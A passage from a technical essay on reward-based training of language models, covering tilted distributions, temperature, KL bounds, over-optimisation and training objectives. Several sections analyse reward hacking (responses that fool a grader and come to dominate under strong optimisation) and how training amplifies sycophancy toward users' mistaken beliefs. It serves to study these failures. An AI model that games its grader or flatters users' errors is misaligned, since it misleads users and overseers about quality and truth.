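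Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, reduce this problem by controlling the randomness. They train agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grader are deterministic, so the only luck comes from the random numbers used to pick tokens. To judge a search query, they replace it with another query and rerun the rest of the episode with the same random numbers. If the query made little difference, the rerun usually ends the same way, so the difference in outcome is zero instead of random.

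The method needs far fewer reruns to detect small effects. With independent reruns, the number required grows with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the number. Halving it only doubles the number when the reruns share randomness and the better choice rarely gets the worse result. The method also reduced the share of decisions credited with the wrong sign to 6.9 per cent, from 21.7 per cent with independent reruns. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 42.7 per cent accuracy on seven sets of questions, against 40.3 per cent for a method that used independent reruns and generated the same number of tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 46.5 and 44.3 per cent.

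This works only if the developer can replay the environment exactly or store its replies. For environments that can't be replayed, *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to take an observed trajectory and predict what would have happened under the same environmental randomness if the agent had acted differently. It then subtracts the predicted return from the real one as a baseline, which cancels the luck common to both. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this reduces the variance of the training update without changing its average.

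Giving every attempt at the same task the same luck takes less computation. Many methods sample a group of attempts for each prompt and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Sakib shows that with this comparison, the average update is correct up to a constant factor whether or not the attempts share their luck. Sharing luck always makes the comparison of rewards less noisy, but it can make the training update noisier. In one example with a single yes-or-no choice, sharing luck reduced the variance of reward differences by 9 per cent but more than doubled the variance of the update.

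In Sakib's experiments with faulty tools, sharing the faults raised the final success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three runs, but missed the study's preset target for learning speed. With a grader that marked 10 per cent of correct results as failures, sharing the faults made almost no difference.

Chance can still bias training if a method transforms rewards before averaging them. GRPO, a popular group-based method, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. The reward was the log-probability of the observed outcome, which is highest on average when the stated probability is correct.

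Suppose the true probability is 0.8, and half of a group's answers say 0.8 while the other half say 0.9. Answering 0.9 gets 0.12 more reward than answering 0.8 when the outcome is yes and 0.69 less when it is no, so 0.8 gets 0.04 more on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, so 0.9 now has the higher average because yes is the more common outcome. The same comparison then favours 0.95 over 0.9, and so on towards 1.

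In a simulation with 20 categories of questions, GRPO drove the predictions to 0.01 or 0.99. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 when Bereket and Leskovec removed the division. They found the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter language model trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, where the gap was 29 points with the division and 4 without it. The exponential in the optimistic backup and the logistic function in DPO cause bias for the same general reason: the average of a transformed reward is not the transform of the average reward.

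Removing chance from the training environment to avoid these problems can make agents worse at their tasks. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents trained with another language model playing the user. When the simulated user's replies were nearly deterministic, the agents kept earning high training rewards while their ability at the tasks declined, because they had adapted to the simulator's habits. Agents trained with a more varied simulated user did not show this decline.

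### Uncertainty about the reward

The reward itself can also be uncertain, even for a plain text response. Suppose a developer's estimate of a response's reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Averaging exp(r/β) over this uncertainty means integrating its product with the bell curve. One can rearrange the combined exponent by completing the square:

r/β − (r − μ)²/(2σ²) = μ/β + σ²/(2β²) − (r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²)

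The last term describes a bell curve of the same width, centred on μ + σ²/β, so it integrates to the same total as the original curve. What remains is the average:

β log E[ exp(r/β) ] = μ + σ²/(2β)

The response gets a bonus of σ²/(2β) because its reward is uncertain. Suppose one response has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.1, their scores are 1.05 and 1.75. Using the mean rewards would favour the first response by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, but averaging the exponentials favours the second by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100.

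The bonus is another case of the agent treating chance as something it can choose. Given that the poorly understood response is "optimal", the posterior for its reward centres on μ + σ²/β = 3.0, five standard deviations above the original estimate. In effect, the agent has concluded that the reward function must be favourable. If the uncertainty is the same for every response to a prompt, the bonus is also the same and cancels in the tilted distribution.

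A developer can add this bonus without intending to. The acceptance test described earlier keeps a response with probability proportional to exp(r/β). If the scores are noisy, the test keeps more of the responses whose scores vary most, because a score above a response's average raises its chance of acceptance more than a score equally far below lowers it. Averaging several scores per response before the test reduces the bonus.

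Averaging does not help if a reward model makes the same error every time it scores a given response. Suppose its errors have the same mean for two kinds of response but a wider spread for one kind. Tilting by its scores favours the kind with the wider spread, since the exponential gives most weight to the responses the reward model overrates. The formula still gives the size of the effect if the errors are normally distributed, with σ as their spread across responses of that kind. Holding chance outcomes at their true probabilities does not remove this bias, because the language model can choose among those responses.

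As with K-learning, a preference for uncertain options is useful only if the agent will learn from the result.

Averaging exp(r/β) over uncertainty in r would be correct if exp(r/β) were a probability of success. But a normal distribution over r has no upper limit, so it includes rewards for which exp(r/β) exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. Treating r as the log-odds of success avoids this problem and changes the effect of uncertainty. With a mean log-odds of 2.2, the probability of success is 0.9 without uncertainty and about 0.8 with a standard deviation of 2. With a mean of −2.2, the same uncertainty raises the probability from 0.1 to about 0.2. Uncertainty therefore lowers the estimated probability of success for a response that will probably succeed, whereas averaging the exponential always raises a response's score.

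## Temperature and how many times the evidence is counted

The tilted distribution multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If r is the log-probability that the response passes some test, Bayes' rule multiplies by exp(r), so β has to be 1. Any other value changes how heavily the evidence counts. Korbak and colleagues describe exp(r/β) as the evidence "scaled by temperature β" and acknowledge that their Bayesian account offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

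### Raising a probability to the tenth power

If p is the probability of passing and r = log p, then exp(r/β) = p^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this is p¹⁰, the probability that ten judges all approve a response if each approves it independently with probability p. The earlier fact-checker passes response A three times as often as C, so conditioning on one pass multiplies the odds of A over C by 3. At β = 0.1 the odds are multiplied by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

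Counting the evidence more than once is sometimes correct. Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their own weights, often classify images better when researchers give the data more weight than Bayes' rule allows. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, traces much of this effect to the way people build image datasets, often including an image only if several labellers agree on what it shows. If S independent labellers each say "cat" with probability p, they all say it with probability p^S, so the single recorded label should count as S labels.

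Aitchison tested this on images with labels from about 50 people each. Extra weight helped a lot when the network saw one label per image, and far less when it saw all 50. A follow-up, *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), found that a weight well below the number of labellers was enough to remove the effect.

Statisticians who distrust a likelihood raise it to a power below 1. This reduces its influence relative to the prior and makes the result more robust (*Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, 2026). A very large power concentrates the posterior around whatever maximises the likelihood (*Semi-Modular Inference*, 2020), which for a language model means the highest-scoring responses. Since reward models are imperfect, this reasoning favours a β above 1 for a reward that is meant as a log-probability.

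### Ten readings of one grader

A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring a response ten times provides no more information than scoring it once. The same is true of a rater whose verdict on a response never changes. Ten approvals from that rater are as probable as one, as with the two fact-checkers who always agree.

Ten different language models would be better, but still far from ten independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effectively independent votes among n judges is

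n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives n if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, and that errors were more strongly correlated within a model family than between families.

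With Kohli's correlation, ten judges would be worth 2.2 independent votes, and no panel could be worth more than 2.6. The formula measures the reliability of a vote and does not give the exact power to which a likelihood should be raised. As a rough guide, though, it gives a β of about 0.45 when ten such judges all approve, and 1 when a single judge approves.

### When a small temperature is justified

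The best defence of a small β is that a reward's units are usually arbitrary. Multiplying all rewards and β by the same number leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, so β = 0.1 can't be read as combining the evidence of ten judges until someone has fixed the scale. For example, the standardised rewards of Ziegler and colleagues have no fixed relation to probabilities of success.

A small β can even be what Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a developer checks a sample of responses and finds that, at every level of the score, those scoring 0.1 higher succeed twice as often. Dividing the reward by 0.1/log 2 ≈ 0.14 then turns it into a log-probability, up to a constant, so β should be 0.14. The developer gets this value from the data, and different data could have given a β of 5. *Semi-Modular Inference* similarly recommends choosing the power by an external criterion, such as how well the result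 predicts test data.

A designer may also just want stronger optimisation. At β = 0.1 the fact-checker's pass rate is almost 90 per cent, compared with 77 per cent after conditioning once. This is legitimate, but β then reflects how much the designer wants passes rather than any additional evidence. The results also depend on the quality of the test, because strong optimisation for passing favours any response that passes for the wrong reasons.

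### How far conditioning can move a model

Exact conditioning limits this danger. If O is the event that the response passes, Bayes' rule gives

π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) = P(O|x,y) / P(O|x) ≤ 1 / P(O|x)

because P(O|x,y) is a probability and cannot exceed 1. No response's probability can therefore rise by a factor of more than 1/P(O|x). Taking logarithms and averaging over π* gives a limit on the KL divergence:

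KL(π*‖π0) = −log P(O|x) + E[ log P(O|x,y) ] ≤ −log P(O|x)

The first limit also applies to any group of responses, since their probabilities can be added. Suppose 20 per cent of the reference model's responses pass and one in a million is dangerous. After conditioning, at most five in a million are dangerous, even if the grader passes every dangerous response. This limit holds however inaccurate the grader is, but the proof relies on exact conditioning, so a trained network that only approximates π* has no such guarantee.

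Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit. It raises a response's probability by a factor of at most N, so picking the best of 100 responses is comparable to conditioning on an event with a probability of 1 per cent. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists log N − 1 + 1/N as the upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling. For N = 100 this bound is 3.6, compared with 4.6 for conditioning.

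The bound is useful only if P(O|x) is reasonably large. As an earlier section showed, subtracting the maximum reward turns any reward with an upper limit into the log-probability of passing an acceptance test. The bound then applies, but P(O|x) may be tiny. In the first worked example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose we add a response D with a reward of 30 that the reference model writes once in a trillion times. At β = 1, D's weight of e³⁰ is about 10.7 trillion, so D makes up 79 per cent of the tilted distribution. After subtracting 30 from every reward, the average chance of acceptance is about 1.3 in a trillion, and the bound allows a response's probability to rise by a factor of 790 billion. The bound therefore places no limit on the probability of any behaviour that the reference model shows more than about once in a trillion responses.

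### A grader that some responses always fool

Counting the evidence repeatedly weakens the limit in the same way. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference model's responses fool the grader and always pass, 30 per cent are good and each pass with probability 0.6, and the remaining 69 per cent never pass. The overall pass rate is 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.19.

After conditioning on one pass, the fooling responses make up 0.01/0.19, or 5 per cent of the output, and the good ones make up 95 per cent. At β = 0.1 the good responses have a weight of only 0.30 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.0018, while the fooling ones keep their weight of 0.01:

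| Times counted | β | Good (%) | Fooling (%) | Pass rate (%) | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | – | 30 | 1 | 19 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 5 | 62 | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 63 | 8.5 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 70 | 30 | 72 | 30 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | 15 | 85 | 94 | 85 times |

The pass rate improves in every row, so a developer watching only that number would see steady progress. Counting the evidence less than once, as the statisticians advise for doubtful likelihoods, would be better in this example. A power of one half would reduce the fooling responses to 4 per cent.

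If the grader's verdicts are independently random each time, 85 per cent is the correct posterior given that this grader passes the response ten times. But ten passes from one grader are poor evidence of quality if some responses always fool it. Judges with different weaknesses would provide much better evidence. If a response that always fools this grader had only a 10 per cent chance of passing each of nine other judges, while good responses still passed each with probability 0.6, such fooling responses would make up about five in a billion of those approved by all ten.

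The grader in the example wrongly passes 1.4 per cent of bad responses. If those errors were random and fell equally on all bad responses, one pass would still leave 5 per cent of the output bad, but ten independent passes would leave practically none. Repeated passes remove random errors in this way, but they magnify systematic ones. After surveying 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion about training with automatic graders in *Checking the Checkers*: random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy, while wrong approvals that a model can learn to trigger sometimes cause collapse even when they are rare at first. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites arithmetic experiments in which the damage depended on the pattern of wrong approvals rather than their overall rate.

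A grader can therefore look good on average and still be unsafe to optimise against. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends measuring the share of correct responses that pass minus the share of incorrect ones that pass. If the difference is zero or negative, more training cannot help. The grader in the example scores 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59, well above zero, yet responses that fool it still dominate at β = 0.1. The measure works best when errors are spread evenly across responses. The paper also warns that a KL penalty can prevent extreme collapse but cannot make a misleading grader useful.

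Even conditioning once can go wrong on hard problems, where P(O|x) is small and the bound is loose. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to a grader that passes all correct answers and a fixed share of wrong ones. If that share is 1 per cent, wrong answers make up 1 per cent of passes when the model solves the problem half the time, and 50 per cent when it solves it 1 per cent of the time. Human experts who rechecked passed answers also found more errors on problems that had taken more attempts.

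### Over-optimisation against learned rewards

Over-optimisation occurs when a measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The older evidence comes from experiments that used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so that true quality was measurable. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported in 2023 that the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model and later declined.

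Korbak and colleagues list a similar square-root pattern among the findings that their Bayesian account does not explain. The pattern follows from the formula for the tilted distribution if rewards are normally distributed across the reference model's responses, with standard deviation σ. Completing the square, as in the previous section, shows that tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β. The KL divergence K is σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ√(2K). This is the gain in the reward being optimised, which matches the gain in true quality only while the reward model remains accurate.

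Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of training data affects this. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed and the developer has M comparisons. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of roughly log(pM), further optimisation cannot be relied on to improve quality. The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by a factor of just 1.4. Conditioning once on an event with a probability of at least 1/(1 + 2pM) is certain to keep the divergence within this budget, whereas lowering β can exceed it.

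They tested the prediction using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and three smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. With noise-free comparisons, the peak gain closely followed √(log M) for all three smaller models, under both best-of-N and exponential tilting. For the smallest model under best-of-N, the √(log M) formula explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 80 per cent for a √M formula. A log M formula did almost as well as √(log M), so it is more certain that the gain grows slowly than that it follows this exact formula. The experiments reweighted sampled responses and did not train a language model on the rewards.

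The accuracy of the reward model's highest scores matters most. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a score that matched true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. As N grew, best-of-N first improved quality and then reduced it. Even when only the top 5 per cent of scores were misleading, a softer selection rule with a tuned temperature achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. Finding the best temperature required measurements of true quality.

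They also state a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation strengthens, whatever the relationship between score and quality. The theorem is too general. Suppose responses are good only if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent. Best-of-N then picks a good response 40 per cent of the time at N = 1, 61 per cent at N = 3, 7 per cent at N = 30 and 99 per cent at N = 5,000. For best-of-N and tilting, the theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Otherwise, a developer who stops at the first peak may miss a better setting.

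*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds over-optimisation in standard best-of-N, whose performance rises and then falls as N grows. Its remedy is to subtract a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar responses, whereas averaging exponentiated rewards adds a bonus for uncertainty. With the penalty, performance kept improving as N increased.

The KL divergence alone does not show when the decline will begin. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments without a reference model, divergences that caused severe over-optimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. A limit of −log P(O|x) on the divergence restricts how much a model can change, but some small changes are harmful.

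### How training amplifies sycophancy

Raters may reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose half of a reference model's responses to a mistaken user agree and half correct the mistake, and raters approve of 70 per cent of the responses that agree and 60 per cent of those that correct. Conditioning on one approval raises the share that agree from 50 to 54 per cent. Counting the approval ten times raises it to 82 per cent.

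Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. They show that the tilted distribution changes the frequency of any behaviour by

Cov( g(x,y), exp(r(x,y)/β) ) / Z(x)

where g is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and the covariance is over the reference model's responses. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when exp(r/β) is higher, on average, for responses that agree with the mistake than for responses that correct it. If exp(r/β) is the probability of approval, this is Bayes' rule: approval makes agreement more likely if agreement makes approval more likely.

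When β is large, the two groups' mean rewards are enough to predict the direction of the change, but when β is small, a few very high rewards can reverse that direction. For example, suppose agreeing responses always earn 1, while corrections earn 3 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, for a lower mean of 0.3. If the reference model agrees half the time, the tilted distribution agrees 55 per cent of the time at β = 2 but only 15 per cent at β = 0.5, because the smaller β puts much more weight on the few corrections that earn 3. A few very high-scoring sycophantic responses would instead increase agreement.

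The bias towards agreement can come from the comparisons themselves. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gap in mean reward between agreeing responses and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward. For example, this happens if raters prefer the agreeing response with probability 0.6 in 95 per cent of pairs and 0.0001 in the other 5 per cent, so that agreement wins 57 per cent of comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, since they may share the mistake in the question.

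To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the share was no lower for the larger reward models. The instructions may also have changed the style of the responses, so part of the gap could come from higher scores for an encouraging tone. The reward models are also much smaller than many in commercial use.

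They then applied best-of-N to another model's responses. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a mistaken belief. If m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting responses, the penalty is

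λ = max( 0, β log(m1/m0) )

In the example with β = 2, λ is 0.40, which brings the share of agreeing responses back from 55 to 50 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that the corrected distribution is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected tilted distribution among all distributions no more sycophantic than the reference model. The penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not reduce the sycophancy already in the reference model.

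They did not test the correction, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also propose a single penalty that holds sycophancy constant on average. Both versions need a classifier that can detect agreement with a false belief, even when the user only implies the belief. A model trained against that classifier may learn to exploit its errors, for example by endorsing a claim through selective framing that the classifier labels as neutral.

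## Training objectives under each reading of the reward

A developer who has a reward and a temperature must still choose a training objective. The options include maximising the reward outright, conditioning on success, imitating filtered samples and maximising the logarithm of the success rate. Only some of these make sense when the reward is not a probability.

### Whether training on rewards is inference

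In their paper on KL penalties, Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models on rewards and that Bayesian inference is a better one. Their first premise is that without a KL penalty, the best policy collapses onto the top-scoring response, or onto several if they tie. They cite repetitive and less varied text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation as signs of this collapse.

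This premise applies whether or not the reward is a probability, since a reward for word count would cause the same collapse. But it depends on a view of what language models are for. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary might care only about the single best output. They reply that the full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

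Tilting weakens the point about uncertainty, because it changes the probabilities meant to express it. Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and answer A is right for 70 per cent of them and answer B for the rest. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.7. Conditioning once on being right raises this to 0.84, and a reward of 1 for correct answers at β = 0.1 raises it to 0.99. *SanSi* (2026) describes a remedy for models that choose from a fixed set of options, which is to subtract the model's probability for its answer from the 0/1 reward. On average, the update then lowers the Brier score, the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, which is smallest here when the model gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. In three runs, this reward gave lower calibration error than supervised training, at about the same accuracy.

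Korbak and colleagues' next premise is that the KL penalty turns the problem into inference. Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*), where π* is the tilted distribution, and they identify this minimisation with variational inference. The equivalence holds for any reward, but calling it inference requires reading the reward probabilistically. The objective's maximum is β log Z(x), and log Z(x) is the log-probability of an event only if exp(r/β) is the probability of that event given the response.

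Exponentiating the reward and normalising it gives a distribution over responses. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) does this and calls the result the human preference distribution. But one can normalise any positive score, and the result describes raters' choices among all responses only if those choices follow Luce's rule.

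Korbak and colleagues end their argument with what they call a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty degenerates, while methods that minimise a KL divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the divergence explains why the combination works, and that "reinforcement learning" is only another description of it.

This is good evidence that a sensible target distribution matters, but the target need not be a posterior. In their paper on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues discuss a model that should mention women in half of its texts. Pure reward maximisation cannot express this aim, but reward maximisation with a KL penalty can. If the reference model π0 mentions women in 20 per cent of its texts, a reward of β log 4 for each such text multiplies their odds by 4 and raises the share to 50 per cent. The result is the distribution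 closest to π0 that meets the target. The factor exp(r/β) = 4 was chosen to move the share from 20 to 50 per cent, and it does not imply that these texts are four times as likely to be good.

In reinforcement learning terms, one can also explain the penalty without Bayes' rule, as a guard against errors in the reward model. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) justifies it as a way to keep the reference model's abilities while adding a new one. These explanations and the Bayesian one lead to the same objective, so we cannot use training results to choose between them.

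### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues also separate modelling, or choosing the distribution a developer wants, from inference, or producing samples from it. This is a more useful part of their proposal, and it does not depend on Bayes' rule. To stop a model from cursing, for example, a developer can give every text without curse words a weight of 1 and every other text a weight of 0, without exponentiating a reward. The developer can then approximate this target by training the model or by discarding bad samples as the model generates them. Separating the two steps also helps distinguish a badly chosen target from a poor approximation of a good one.

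Jiao and colleagues approximate the tilted distribution by drawing N responses from the reference model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). If the rewards are bounded, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the tilted distribution as N grows.

Training can minimise the divergence in either direction. KL(π‖π*) averages over the trained model's responses, so it heavily penalises writing what the target almost rules out. KL(π*‖π), the forward divergence, averages over the target's responses, so it heavily penalises leaving any of them out. Minimising the forward divergence is the same as maximising

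E[ exp(r(x,y)/β) log π(y|x) ] / Z(x), averaging over the reference model's responses

This is ordinary supervised training with a weight on each example. Jiao and colleagues propose it as "RL-free alignment". Its weakness is that a few samples can carry almost all the weight. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a thousand weighted samples are equivalent to about 370 equally weighted ones at β = 1 and about 18 at β = 0.5.

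Distributional policy gradient methods sample responses from the model being trained rather than from the reference model. They weight each response by its unnormalised target probability divided by its probability under the current model. Korbak and colleagues found that the updates were still noisy, and that subtracting Z, the target's normalising constant, from the weights made training more stable and reduced the number of samples needed.

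If the network can represent the target exactly, minimizing either divergence gives the same distribution. Otherwise, the choice of method can in practice lead to very different distributions.

### Comparing objectives on one example

Suppose the reference model writes a stock answer with probability 0.90, a good answer with probability 0.09 and an excellent answer with probability 0.01. The probability p that a reader finds each answer acceptable is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99 respectively. The last column of the table shows what would happen if readers actually accepted the excellent answer only 30 per cent of the time, rather than the estimated 99.

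| Objective | Stock | Good | Excellent | Accepted (%) | Accepted if the estimate is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 53 | 53 |
| Condition on acceptability | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 55 | 54 |
| Weight by the odds, p/(1−p) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 76 | 46 |
| Use p as the reward, β = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 80 | 57 |
| Maximise acceptability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 30 |

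Conditioning hardly changes the model. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) explains why: for a single choice, the relative gain in the success rate equals the variance of p under the reference model divided by the square of p's mean. Here the gain is 3.4 per cent, which raises acceptance from 53.2 to 55.0 per cent. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and conditioning closes only 1 per cent of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better action.

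Russo also proves that conditioning maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement subject to a limit on the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses especially heavily. Exact conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate. It suits a designer who wants the reference model's own distribution over acceptable responses, for example to preserve the model's variety or to simulate the people it learned from.

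Training on log-odds rewards, such as Bradley–Terry scores, at β = 1 weights answers by their odds. One aim that would justify this is to match each answer's share of all approvals when a developer reuses every sampled response until a reader rejects it. If readers judge independently, the three answers receive an average of 1, 4 and 99 approvals each time they are sampled, so weighting by the odds gives those shares. Few developers have this aim, but anyone who uses raw preference scores as rewards gets odds weighting or something similar.

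Using p as the reward suits a designer who wants a high acceptance rate but also wants to penalize divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a gain of ten percentage points in acceptance offsets one unit of KL divergence. The good answer is the most probable under the optimal policy because the excellent answer is nine times rarer under π0, and its 0.19 advantage in acceptability multiplies its relative weight by only e^(0.19/0.1), or about 6.7.

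Always giving the excellent answer is right if the designer cares only about the acceptance rate and trusts an estimate for a response that the reference model writes once in a hundred attempts.

### Verifiers that answer yes or no

For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a verifier that gives 1 to a correct response and 0 to any other. The tilted distribution then multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β). If the reference model is correct 1 per cent of the time, the tilted distribution is correct 2.7 per cent of the time at β = 1, 60 per cent at β = 0.2 and 99.6 per cent at β = 0.1.

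With a binary reward, the tilted distribution approaches the reference model conditioned on correctness as β falls. Dymetman (2026) calls this limit the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. A small β therefore makes a single act of conditioning more exact, whereas with a reward of log p it counts the same evidence many times. A finite β has the same effect as conditioning on a test that passes every correct response and a share e^(−1/β) of the wrong ones.

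The same β has very different effects on easy and hard prompts. For 90 per cent of responses to be correct, β has to be 0.15 if the reference model is correct 1 per cent of the time, 0.23 if it is correct 10 per cent of the time and 0.46 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the share of correct responses and working out β from it.

Changing β changes the total probability of correct responses but not their relative frequencies. The KL divergence between two of these tilted distributions is therefore the same as between two biased coins, each with a probability of heads equal to one model's probability of being correct. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) proves this for the divergence from the target to the current model. It also shows that an idealised form of gradient training passes through this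 same family of distributions.

Without a KL penalty, every distribution over correct responses earns the maximum reward of 1, so a model that always repeats one correct proof scores the same as one that writes many different correct proofs. This qualifies Korbak and colleagues' first premise, because reward maximisation allows collapse in this setting but does not require it. Among these distributions, the KL penalty favours the filtered model, which is the closest to π0.

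A developer cannot train a model to match the filtered model by minimising KL(π‖π*). The filtered model gives wrong answers zero probability and any ordinary language model gives them some, so this divergence is always infinite. The forward divergence, KL(π*‖π), is finite, and minimising it amounts to supervised training on the reference model's correct responses.

Dymetman shows that the two objectives can give different results when a network cannot represent the filtered model. In his example, a response is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last tokens match. The reference model is correct about 35 per cent of the time. In the trained model, the last token can depend only on the second token, not on the first. At β = 0.2, training on penalised reward puts 97 per cent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, while the filtered model gives about half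 of its probability to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, training on penalised reward puts 97 per cent on 000 alone.

Dymetman counts this collapse as a failure, which it is if the aim is to approximate the filtered model. But the same network trained to minimise the forward divergence produces correct sequences only 39 per cent of the time. A developer would therefore choose the collapsed model to get one correct answer and the forward-divergence model to get variety. A network that can represent the filtered model could in principle provide both, but Dymetman found that gradient training still collapsed at small β.

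The verifier's errors also carry over to the filtered model. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a correct answer must get several replacements all right, but the verifier checks only the last pair. Every correct answer passes, and so do some wrong ones. Conditioning on a pass doesn't change the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones that pass, however small β is.

### Maximising success or its logarithm

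Let p(x) be a model's success rate on prompt x. Reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward maximises the average of p(x) over prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average of log p(x) instead. This divides each prompt's gradient by p(x), since ∇log p(x) = ∇p(x)/p(x).

The average of p and the sum of log p rank all models the same way on a single prompt, but they can disagree when an update must favour one prompt over another. Suppose an update can raise the success rate on a hard prompt from 1 to 2 per cent or on an easier one from 50 to 60 per cent. Improving the easier prompt adds ten times as much to the average of p, but improving the hard one adds more to the sum of log p (0.69 versus 0.18).

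The average success rate p is the right objective for a designer who wants to solve as many problems as possible. The sum of log p is the log-probability of solving every problem on the first attempt, if the attempts are independent. On two problems, a model with success rates of 0.9 and 0.2 solves more on average than a model with rates of 0.5 and 0.5, but it solves both with probability 0.18 instead of 0.25.

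The paper proves that the gradient of log p is the average gradient of log πθ(y|x) over the model's successful responses. Each update in log-success training is therefore a small supervised step towards the current model conditioned on success. But this target changes with the model, and nothing in the objective keeps the final model close to π0.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common algorithms differ mainly in this kind of transformation. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, maximises p itself. Training on the average of the successful samples comes close to maximising log p, and GRPO comes close to maximising the arcsine of √p. The table shows the resulting weight on a prompt's gradient:

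| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | Log success, 16 samples | Exact log success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
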